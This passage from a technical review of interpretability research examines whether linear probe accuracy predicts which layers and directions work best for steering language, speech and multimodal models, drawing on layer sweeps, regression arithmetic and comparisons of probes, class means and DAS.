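| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 0.81 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The most accurate layer for probing ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 of the model's depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count the probing and steering curves as separate if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second condition, so the curves peak at different layers but still tend to rise and fall together to some extent.

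The paper's best-known figure, a 26-fold difference in effect, comes from Qwen2.5-Omni. Steering at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than steering in a random direction did. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. Comparing single layers is fairer. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, although the 95% confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. In a larger set of outputs, the effect at layer 18 was 0.19.

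The accuracy curve for Qwen2.5-Omni shows how well probes trained on audio or images classify emotion in text, so it could peak at a different layer from the curve for probes trained and tested on text.

Wang and colleagues call the band from 0.48 to 0.74 an "architectural invariant", which is a strong claim to base on three models. Three points placed at random between 0 and 1 would fall within a band that narrow about 17% of the time. Steering also had little effect on MiniCPM-o. Editing four of its layers raised the probability of joy by only 0.02, so its best layer may stand out mainly because of noise.

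Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found no common band of layers for steering seven text models from one language to another. In the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while steering from English to Spanish worked around layers 5 to 7 and around layers 17 to 21. Steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers than steering from English to Chinese.

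This asymmetry is a problem for anyone who chooses a layer by accuracy alone. A probe that distinguishes English from Chinese has the same accuracy curve whichever way the researcher steers. If the best layers differ between the two directions, that curve can't predict both.

### Two losses, one architecture

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They studied diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine every position in parallel over many steps. Two of these models, MDLM and SEDD, have GPT-2's architecture with 12 layers and learned from the same data, but with different training losses. The researchers probed each layer for whether a film review was positive or negative, then steered three neighbouring layers at a time. They measured how far the share of positive outputs moved between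 the strongest push in each direction:

| Model | Training loss | Most accurate layer | Accuracy there | Effect of steering layers 5–7 | Effect of steering layers 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Absorbing | 8 | 84.7% | 74.2 points | 62.1 points |
| SEDD | Score-entropy | 11 | 83.2% | 38.8 points | 90.8 points |

In MDLM, probes were most accurate in the later layers, but steering worked best in the middle layers. In SEDD, both worked best in the later layers. Using probe accuracy to choose which layers to steer would therefore have worked well in SEDD but less well in MDLM.

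In MDLM, however, choosing which layers to steer by probe accuracy would have been nearly optimal. Steering layers 7 to 9, which are centred on the most accurate layer, had an effect of 70.3 points, 3.9 below the best result.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training loss, not the architecture, determines whether the peaks separate. The evidence is thin because it comes from only one trained model per loss. Their results for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, also fit this conclusion poorly. Dream was trained with the absorbing loss, like MDLM, but in direct comparisons steering worked better at layer 17 for sentiment and layer 23 for topic, which are also the most accurate layers for those properties.

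### Speech models

In speech recognition, the relationship between probe accuracy and steering varied across settings. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) probed three models for the speaker's sex or gender, age and accent. They then steered the vectors of groups with high error rates towards those of groups with lower error rates to see whether the models would make fewer mistakes.

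For sex or gender in Whisper, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. Probes were most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. Steering along a probe's weights instead of the difference between group averages gave a correlation of −0.29. For age in HuBERT, on the same collection of recordings, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. On a second collection, the correlation was 0.51.

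The benefits of steering were very small, which makes the low correlations hard to interpret. In 22 follow-up runs, steering never reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. The two groups in the Whisper comparison differed by only 0.76 points to begin with. Noise in the measured benefit pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation between accuracy and the benefit of steering in Whisper could be stronger than 0.004.

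### Why the peaks can separate

A layer may still hold information that the model has finished using, as BERT's last few layers do with the subject's number.

Another explanation is that an edit near the end of the model has too few layers left to act on it. Wang and colleagues applied Qwen2.5-Omni's output matrix to the vectors at every layer to see which words ranked highest. The word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, a few layers after the point where steering worked best. They argue that the model has already selected a word by layer 27. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that the layers after an edit amplify it, so an earlier edit is amplified more.

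The last layer has another disadvantage in models that generate one word at a time. No attention layer takes its output as input, so an edit there can affect later words only by changing the next word.

But an edit can work even when few layers remain after it. SEDD has as many layers as MDLM, and steering SEDD works best in its later layers. Canby and colleagues made BERT rank the wrong verb form above the right one almost every time by editing only its last layer. A late edit can work well if the output step turns the added direction into the intended word. This is easier for a choice between "lock" and "locks" than for a joyful tone, which many different words can convey.

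Later layers may also undo an edit. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence, and trained linear probes to predict those ratings from the model's vectors. They chose layer 9 for steering because the probes were close to their best there. Adding the probe's weights at that layer alone didn't change the ratings, because the shift towards happiness disappeared within a few layers, as probes at later layers showed. The shift lasted to the output when they steered seven or eight neighbouring layers together.

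Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, meaning that later layers correct the edit. That is plausible, but their measurements would look much the same without any correction. The added vector stays in the running total unless a later layer cancels it. Each later probe has its own weights, so the edit could seem to fade because those probes read other directions. Measuring how much of the added vector remains at each layer would help to distinguish these explanations. Steering at a single layer did work when they used the difference between average vectors instead of the probe's weights, so the choice of layer wasn't the whole problem.

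Bourrel and colleagues found something similar when they steered the speech model Wav2Vec2 at layer 4 from male towards female speakers. At the next layer, a probe classified almost 100% of male speakers as female, up from 8% without steering. By the final layer, the share was 41% with steering and 40% without it, and the steered model made slightly more mistakes.

Finally, the peak in probe accuracy may not be real. Sentiment probes on Dream scored 98.2% at layer 17 and 98.0% at layers 20, 23 and 27. With 2,000 texts, the standard error of each score is about 0.3 points, which is larger than layer 17's 0.2-point lead. A new sample of reviews could easily move the peak by ten layers. When a curve is this flat, the distance between its peak and the best layer for steering means very little.

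### A rule that adds remaining depth

Wang and colleagues tried to predict the best layer for steering by combining accuracy with the number of layers left. If $A_\ell$ is probe accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of the last layer, their rule is

$$\mathrm{effect}_\ell \propto \max(0,\ A_\ell - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L - \ell - \tau).$$

Here $\theta$ is the accuracy a layer needs before steering works at all, and $\tau$ is the number of later layers an edit needs. Suppose a model's last layer is number 27, $\theta = 0.54$, $\tau = 0$, and accuracy is 0.56 at layer 14, 0.62 at layer 20 and 0.64 at layer 24. The rule gives these layers scores of $0.02 \times 13 = 0.26$, $0.08 \times 7 = 0.56$ and $0.10 \times 3 = 0.30$, so layer 20 scores highest even though layer 24 is more accurate.

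With the best settings for each model, the rule gave the right layer for Qwen2.5-Omni and was one layer off for Phi-4. For MiniCPM-o, it gave layer 10, nine layers before the measured peak at layer 19.

The two successes are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem, because the researchers chose $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model to match the peak the rule was meant to predict. The settings also differed widely, with $\tau$ at 0 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 14 for Phi-4, so they offer little guidance for a new model.

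The rule was bound to fail on MiniCPM-o because it can never place the best layer for steering after the most accurate one. Beyond that layer, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so neither factor can be larger. MiniCPM-o's most accurate layer is 10, and no choice of $\theta$ and $\tau$ could have brought the error below nine layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor is missing, perhaps an earliest depth at which a given model responds to edits. A simpler possibility is that MiniCPM-o's measured peak is unreliable, because the model responds only weakly to steering.

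### Comparing models instead of layers

Probe accuracy might still help compare whole models, if models whose vectors encode grammar more readably also handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 openly available transformers. They trained three kinds of probe to recover sentence structure and scored each by the share of words it linked to the right partner, such as a subject to its verb. They also tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

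Probe scores did not clearly predict performance on BLiMP as a whole, on individual grammatical phenomena or on selected sets of difficult pairs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to know how well a model handles syntax should test its behaviour directly.

Despite this result, the models may still use the structure that the probes recover. A probe has to link every word in a sentence correctly, while a BLiMP item usually depends on one or two relations, so a model could do well on BLiMP even if its probe does poorly. Models also differ in vector size, which affects how well a probe can fit. The study gives a reason not to rank models by probe accuracy, but it leaves open whether accuracy is useful for comparing layers within one model.

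### Accuracy as a way to narrow the search

The main argument for starting with probes is that they take less computation than steering. Wang and colleagues had to generate 16,800 texts to measure steering at all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. Their probes needed 375 examples, and running the model once on each example gives the vectors for every layer.

Probe accuracy should also help somewhat in principle. Lasri and colleagues point out that a model can use a property only if its vectors contain it in some extractable form. If well-trained linear and MLP probes both stay near the baseline at some layer and position, the model probably isn't relying on the property there, though it may be reading it from another word. Steering is a partial exception because the edit itself supplies the information. But researchers usually find the edit's direction by comparing vectors for inputs with and without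 the property, which reveals little if the vectors don't differ.

The layer sweeps offer some support for the idea that the model uses the layers where probes are most accurate. Probe accuracy and steering correlated at 0.36 to 0.55 in the omni-modal models, and in HuBERT the best layers for age were next to each other. Bourrel and colleagues accept that probes can narrow the search in some settings, although they found no rule that works across architectures. In all four diffusion models that Zhou and colleagues studied, the layers they reported as best for steering sentiment had probe accuracies within about two points of the highest.

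That shortlist would still have been long. In MDLM, layers 5 to 11, seven of the 12, are within two points of the best. In SEDD, the list would include the embedding, whose accuracy of 81.5% is within two points of the peak. A stricter cut-off shortens the list but may remove the layer that matters. In BERT, for example, deleting part of speech at masked positions did some of the greatest damage around layer 3, well before the layers where probes could read it accurately.

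Probes are therefore safer for ruling layers out than for choosing one. A researcher could drop the layers where both kinds of probe stay near the baseline, then try edits at several of the remaining layers, comparing each with a random edit of the same size. Output quality also needs checking, especially for edits late in the model. Srivastav tested strong steering across the full depth of several models, and in every model the output became repetitive or otherwise broke down beyond some depth, typically about three quarters of the way through. At those layers, an edit can appear to succeed completely because the model is repeating a few words in the target language.

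## Whether an accurate probe finds the direction the model uses

After choosing a layer, a researcher still has to choose a direction in which to edit its vectors. Many directions at the same layer can separate singular subjects from plural ones. The weight vector of the probe with the highest validation accuracy may not give the best edit, because probes are trained only to predict. In several experiments, a less accurate probe at the same layer gave a much better edit, and the arithmetic of regression helps to explain why.

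### How regression weights each direction

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied linear probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, by least squares. An unregularized probe minimizes only the squared error, while a ridge probe, the kind Li and Subramani used, minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, scaled by $\lambda$.

The calculation is easiest along the principal directions of the vectors, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Let $z_{ij}$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along direction $i$, and $f_j$ the target, both shifted to average zero over $n$ examples. The probe's weights $w_i$ minimize

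$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_i w_i z_{ij} - f_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2.$$

Expanding the square produces products of coordinates along different directions, which sum to zero because the coordinates are uncorrelated. We can therefore solve for each weight separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j z_{ij} f_j}{\sum_j z_{ij}^2 + \lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n},$$

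where $\mathrm{cov}_i$ is the direction's covariance with the target and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance.

Without a penalty, a direction that barely varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance with the target. Even a direction unrelated to the target has a sample covariance with a typical size of $\sigma_i \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$ by chance, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation.

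Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and the model uses one of two directions. The other is nearly constant and has only a chance covariance with the target:

| | Direction the model uses | Nearly constant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.001 |
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.0000112 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.25 | 11.2 |
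| Weight with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.19 | 0.000009 |

The unregularized probe puts about 45 times as much weight on the nearly constant direction as on the direction the model uses. This hardly affects its predictions, because the nearly constant direction typically contributes about 0.01 to them and the used direction contributes 0.5. But the smallest change to the vector that raises the probe's prediction by 1 moves the nearly constant direction by 0.089 and the used direction by only 0.002, a thousandth of its standard deviation, so this edit probably leaves the model's output the same.

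As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the target, so a direction unrelated to the target gets little weight even if it varies a great deal.

### Two models with a known correct answer

Emneby and colleagues tested this in two settings where they could calculate what an edit should do. One was a four-layer toy transformer that predicts sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best predictor tracks the probability of each state. The researchers edited the vectors to encode different probabilities and compared the model's next predictions with those that follow from the new probabilities.

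The other was Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. At layer 8, the researchers took the vector $h$ for one person and replaced its component along a unit direction $v$ with the component from another person's vector, $h'$:

$$\hat{h} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

If the model uses $v$ for birth year, the intervention should move its answer to the other person's decade. The intervention loss is the squared error between the model's expected decade after the intervention and the other person's decade.

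They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until edits along it have the intended effect on the output, regardless of how well the direction predicts the property.

| Model | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unregularized probe | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
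| Toy transformer | Ridge probe | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

In Llama, the lower a direction's probe loss, the higher its intervention loss. Editing along the unregularized probe's direction was no better than not editing. Editing along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the intervention loss to 7.07, which still corresponds to a typical error of about 2.7 decades.

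These ridge probes use the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss. Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen probes with different penalties, all trained only to predict the target. As the penalty increased, probe loss rose steadily, while intervention loss fell and then rose again.

Directions that are useless one at a time might still work in combination. To check, the researchers restricted DAS to the 100 principal directions in Llama with the largest unregularized weights. DAS found no combination that had a meaningful effect on the output.

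A validation set would have exposed the problem in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues held out 20% of the examples, the unregularized probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out examples, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy transformer, however, validation would have led to choosing the wrong probe. The unregularized probe's loss on held-out sequences was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's (0.00043 against 0.0049), but its edits still had no effect.

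Sampling noise can't explain the toy result, because the main dataset contains every sequence of one to eight symbols. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ holds 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. The researchers don't identify why this direction covaries with the target. It may be a by-product of the model's final normalization step, where they took the vectors, because that step usually makes one combination of entries constant apart from rounding error.

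The evidence is also limited to two models and to probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes predict categories. Apart from the held-out checks, the probe losses come from the same examples that trained the probes. In Llama, people's vectors vary over 13 times as much along the ridge direction as along the unregularized one, so swapping components along the ridge direction moves the vector much further. The experiment shows that ordinary variation along the unregularized direction doesn't affect the answer, but a much larger change might.

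### Subject number and other grammar in Pythia

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) had already compared probes with DAS on categories, using 29 grammatical tasks and nine sizes of Pythia. One task pairs sentences such as "The author near the senators", which needs "is", and "The authors near the senators", which needs "are". The researchers swapped the component along one direction between the two sentences, as in the formula above, and measured how far the odds moved towards the other sentence's verb. The scale is a natural logarithm, so an effect of 3 multiplies those odds by about 20.

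They also tested the difference between class means, which is the average vector for one label minus the average for the other, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which divides that difference by the covariance of the vectors. These are averages over all tasks and layers, at the best position in each layer:

| Pythia model | DAS | Linear probe | Class means | LDA | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
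| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

We would expect LDA's near-zero effect from the regression formula, because LDA divides by variance without a penalty. Adding a penalty also increased the probes' effects. In Pythia-70M, a penalty on squared weights raised the probe's effect from 1.72 to 2.70, and a larger penalty lowered it to 2.57. Arora and colleagues left the reason open. The weighting of nearly constant directions is a plausible explanation, although the derivation by Emneby and colleagues doesn't cover probes that predict categories.

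The penalty also decides whether probes beat class means. Arora and colleagues chose it by the effect of the edits, not by accuracy. Without it, the probe's effect in the three smallest models would have been 0.85, 1.77 and 1.72, compared with 1.04, 1.80 and 2.12 for class means. (The figures without a penalty come from a separate set of similar sentences.)

For a property like subject number in "the boy with the keys", an accurate probe can also find a direction that works well for editing. On the "author near the senators" task in Pythia-70M, editing along a well-tuned probe's direction had an effect of 4.66, nearly as large as the 4.96 from swapping the entire vector.

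DAS's much larger effects don't prove that it finds the directions the model normally uses. In one task, "No consultant…" should lead to "any" and "The consultant…" to "some". Pythia-14M got only 56% of these right. Swapping the whole vector had an effect of 0.68, but DAS had an effect of 5.62. DAS apparently forced the output in a way that the model doesn't use on ordinary text.

Arora and colleagues tested for this by replacing the correct next words with "dog" and "give", then subtracting each method's effect on these arbitrary words from its effect on the real ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the resulting scores were 2.48 for DAS and 3.79 for the probe. The subtraction raised the probe's score because its edits had moved the arbitrary words slightly the wrong way. The probe scored higher than DAS at every model size from 160M up. A small angle between the probe and DAS directions, which Emneby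 and colleagues report for their ridge probes, is therefore weaker evidence than the success of the edits.

### Why class means can give a better edit

A probe can point in the wrong direction even without sampling noise. Let $y$ be the subject's number and $d$ the distractor's, each $+1$ for singular and $-1$ for plural, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose the model stores the subject's number along $(1,0)$ and the distractor's along $(1,1)$, so the vector is $(y+d,\ d)$.

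The best probe has weights $(1,-1)$. It subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives exactly $y$. The class means are $(1,0)$ for singular subjects and $(-1,0)$ for plural ones, so their difference is $(2,0)$. A probe with this difference as its weights uses only the first entry, which is zero whenever the two nouns disagree, and its accuracy is 75%.

A sentence with two singular nouns is at $(2,1)$. To make its subject plural, we can subtract the class-mean difference, which gives $(0,1)$, exactly the vector for a plural subject and a singular distractor. Editing along the accurate probe's weights instead subtracts $(1,-1)$ and gives $(1,2)$. The probe then classifies the subject as plural, but the distractor's value has doubled from 1 to 2. The probe's weights cancel out the distractor to isolate the subject's number, so an edit along them changes the distractor too.

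If singular subjects usually come with singular distractors, the difference between the class means reflects the number of both nouns, so an edit along that difference changes both.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a large advantage for class means in Llama-2-13B. They trained directions on simple true and false statements, then used them to change whether the model labelled Spanish–English translations as true or false. An effect of 1 means the model treats false statements as confidently true as genuine true ones, or the reverse. The two figures in each cell are for false-to-true and true-to-false edits:

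| Training statements | Method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | Logistic probe | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Which country a city is in | Class means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic probe | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Class means | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic probe | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
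| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Class means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |

The methods classified the translations with very similar accuracy, so validation accuracy would have given little reason to prefer class means. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the translations but weakened the edits in the 13B model. In the 70B model, the choice of method mattered much less.

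*MURANO* (2026) repeated some of the 13B experiments and matched the class-mean effects to within 0.03. Its probe accuracies differed from the originals by up to 10.5 percentage points, so in this case the effects of the edits were reproduced more closely than the accuracies.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from the class means of texts that ended in a likely or an unlikely word, with no true or false labels. Edits along that direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Llama-2-70B assigns much higher probability to true translations than to false ones (a correlation of 0.95), so the edits may have worked by changing how likely a statement seemed.

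The logistic probes' disadvantage may come partly from smaller edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. The more a probe's direction tilts away from the difference between the class means, the shorter the edit needed to produce this shift.

### Reading and steering at the same side effect

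Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed this difference by comparing directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They tested a series of directions running from an accurate probe to the class-mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for that covariance, while a very large one leaves only the difference between the means. Both give the same direction if the difference between the means lies along a principal direction of the variation within each class, which is always true when the vectors vary equally in every direction. The most accurate linear probe and the class means then give the same edit.

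In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, probing and steering worked best at different values of $\lambda$. For both truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best when $\lambda$ was one to three times the average variance per entry, which Sadeghi and Becker call $\tau$. At those values, a random example with the property scored higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the class-mean difference. Steering worked best at much larger values, from $10\tau$ to $316\tau$.

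How much this matters depends on the property and the texts. In the main experiment, the probe read complete reviews or answers, while steering started from different prompts. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated it with closely matched texts. The table gives the effect of steering at $\lambda = \tau$, near the best probe, as a share of the effect of the class-mean difference:

| Property | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
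|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With the original texts, the best sentiment probes, two of which were at $3\tau$, steered about as well as class means (99% to 111% of their effect). Picking a sentiment probe by validation accuracy would have lost almost none of the effect, while picking a truthfulness probe the same way would have lost between a third and four fifths of it.

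The best direction for steering was closer to the class means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, although the ranges of near-best values overlapped in a few of them. The directions come from a formula, not from trained probes, so an ordinary logistic probe could fall elsewhere in the series.

No single penalty seems to suit every model. In the Llama-2-7B experiment on birth years, the ridge probe that worked best for editing had $\lambda/n = 1.25$. One principal direction has a variance of 25,570, so the average variance over all 4,096 directions is more than 6. The best penalty was therefore at most about a fifth of the average variance, far below the range that worked best for Sadeghi and Becker.

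### Near-perfect probes in two multimodal models

In a more extreme case, from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, probes distinguished navigation puzzles from logic expressions, both given as text, in two models that also process images. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B and at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of BAGEL's pathway for understanding images.

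The researchers then removed one direction from the vectors, the difference between the average text vector and the average image vector. Removing it at layer 5 of Chameleon lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6. Removing it in layers 21 to 27 of BAGEL did no more damage to spatial tasks than to the other tasks.

The near-perfect scores are weak evidence because a probe could tell the tasks apart by their words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "and" in the other. A harder test used only navigation puzzles, and the probe predicted whether the route ended ahead of the start or behind it. After correcting for unequal label frequencies, it was 80.7% accurate at Chameleon's layer 5 and 79.5% at BAGEL's layer 27. Spatial information was about equally readable at both layers, but the edit had a selective effect only in Chameleon.

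Probes given only the vector's component along the edited direction did reflect the difference. They distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy at Chameleon's layer 5 but 73% at BAGEL's layer 27. This restricted test measures how much of the information lies along that direction.

The Chameleon result needs some caution. The model started with about 41% accuracy on navigation questions with two possible answers. If the edit had only removed spatial information, accuracy should have moved towards the 50% expected from guessing, but it fell to about 14%, so the edit may have changed how the model answers too. It was also stronger than the BAGEL edit, which removed only 30% of the component along its direction.

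The model may use more than one direction. At layer 5 of Chameleon, the difference between the average vectors for the two tasks is almost perpendicular to the one between text and images, but removing either affected the model's answers. The text–image direction accounts for only about 0.14% of the vectors' variation at that layer, so a direction can affect the answers even if the vectors vary little along it.

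### Choosing a probe by its edits

These results favour keeping several candidate directions at each layer, including those from probes with different regularisation penalties and the difference between class means. Researchers can then compare the effects of editing along each direction when the side effects are equal. Validation accuracy is useful for detecting overfitted probes, but it is a poor basis for choosing between directions with similar scores.

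The comparison needs new examples, because a direction chosen for its effects can also overfit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, including probe weights and class means. One method trained the edit directly on a reward. The reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks the edit did no better than a random direction of the same size. None of the seven methods gave a consistent improvement, although the tests were small.

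Multiplying a direction by the model's output matrix is a check that takes less compute. It shows which words the direction would favour if no later layer changed it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked better where the concept could already be decoded from the vectors with the output matrix. This check is most informative near the end of a model. In earlier layers, it could lead researchers to reject a direction that later layers turn into the intended output.
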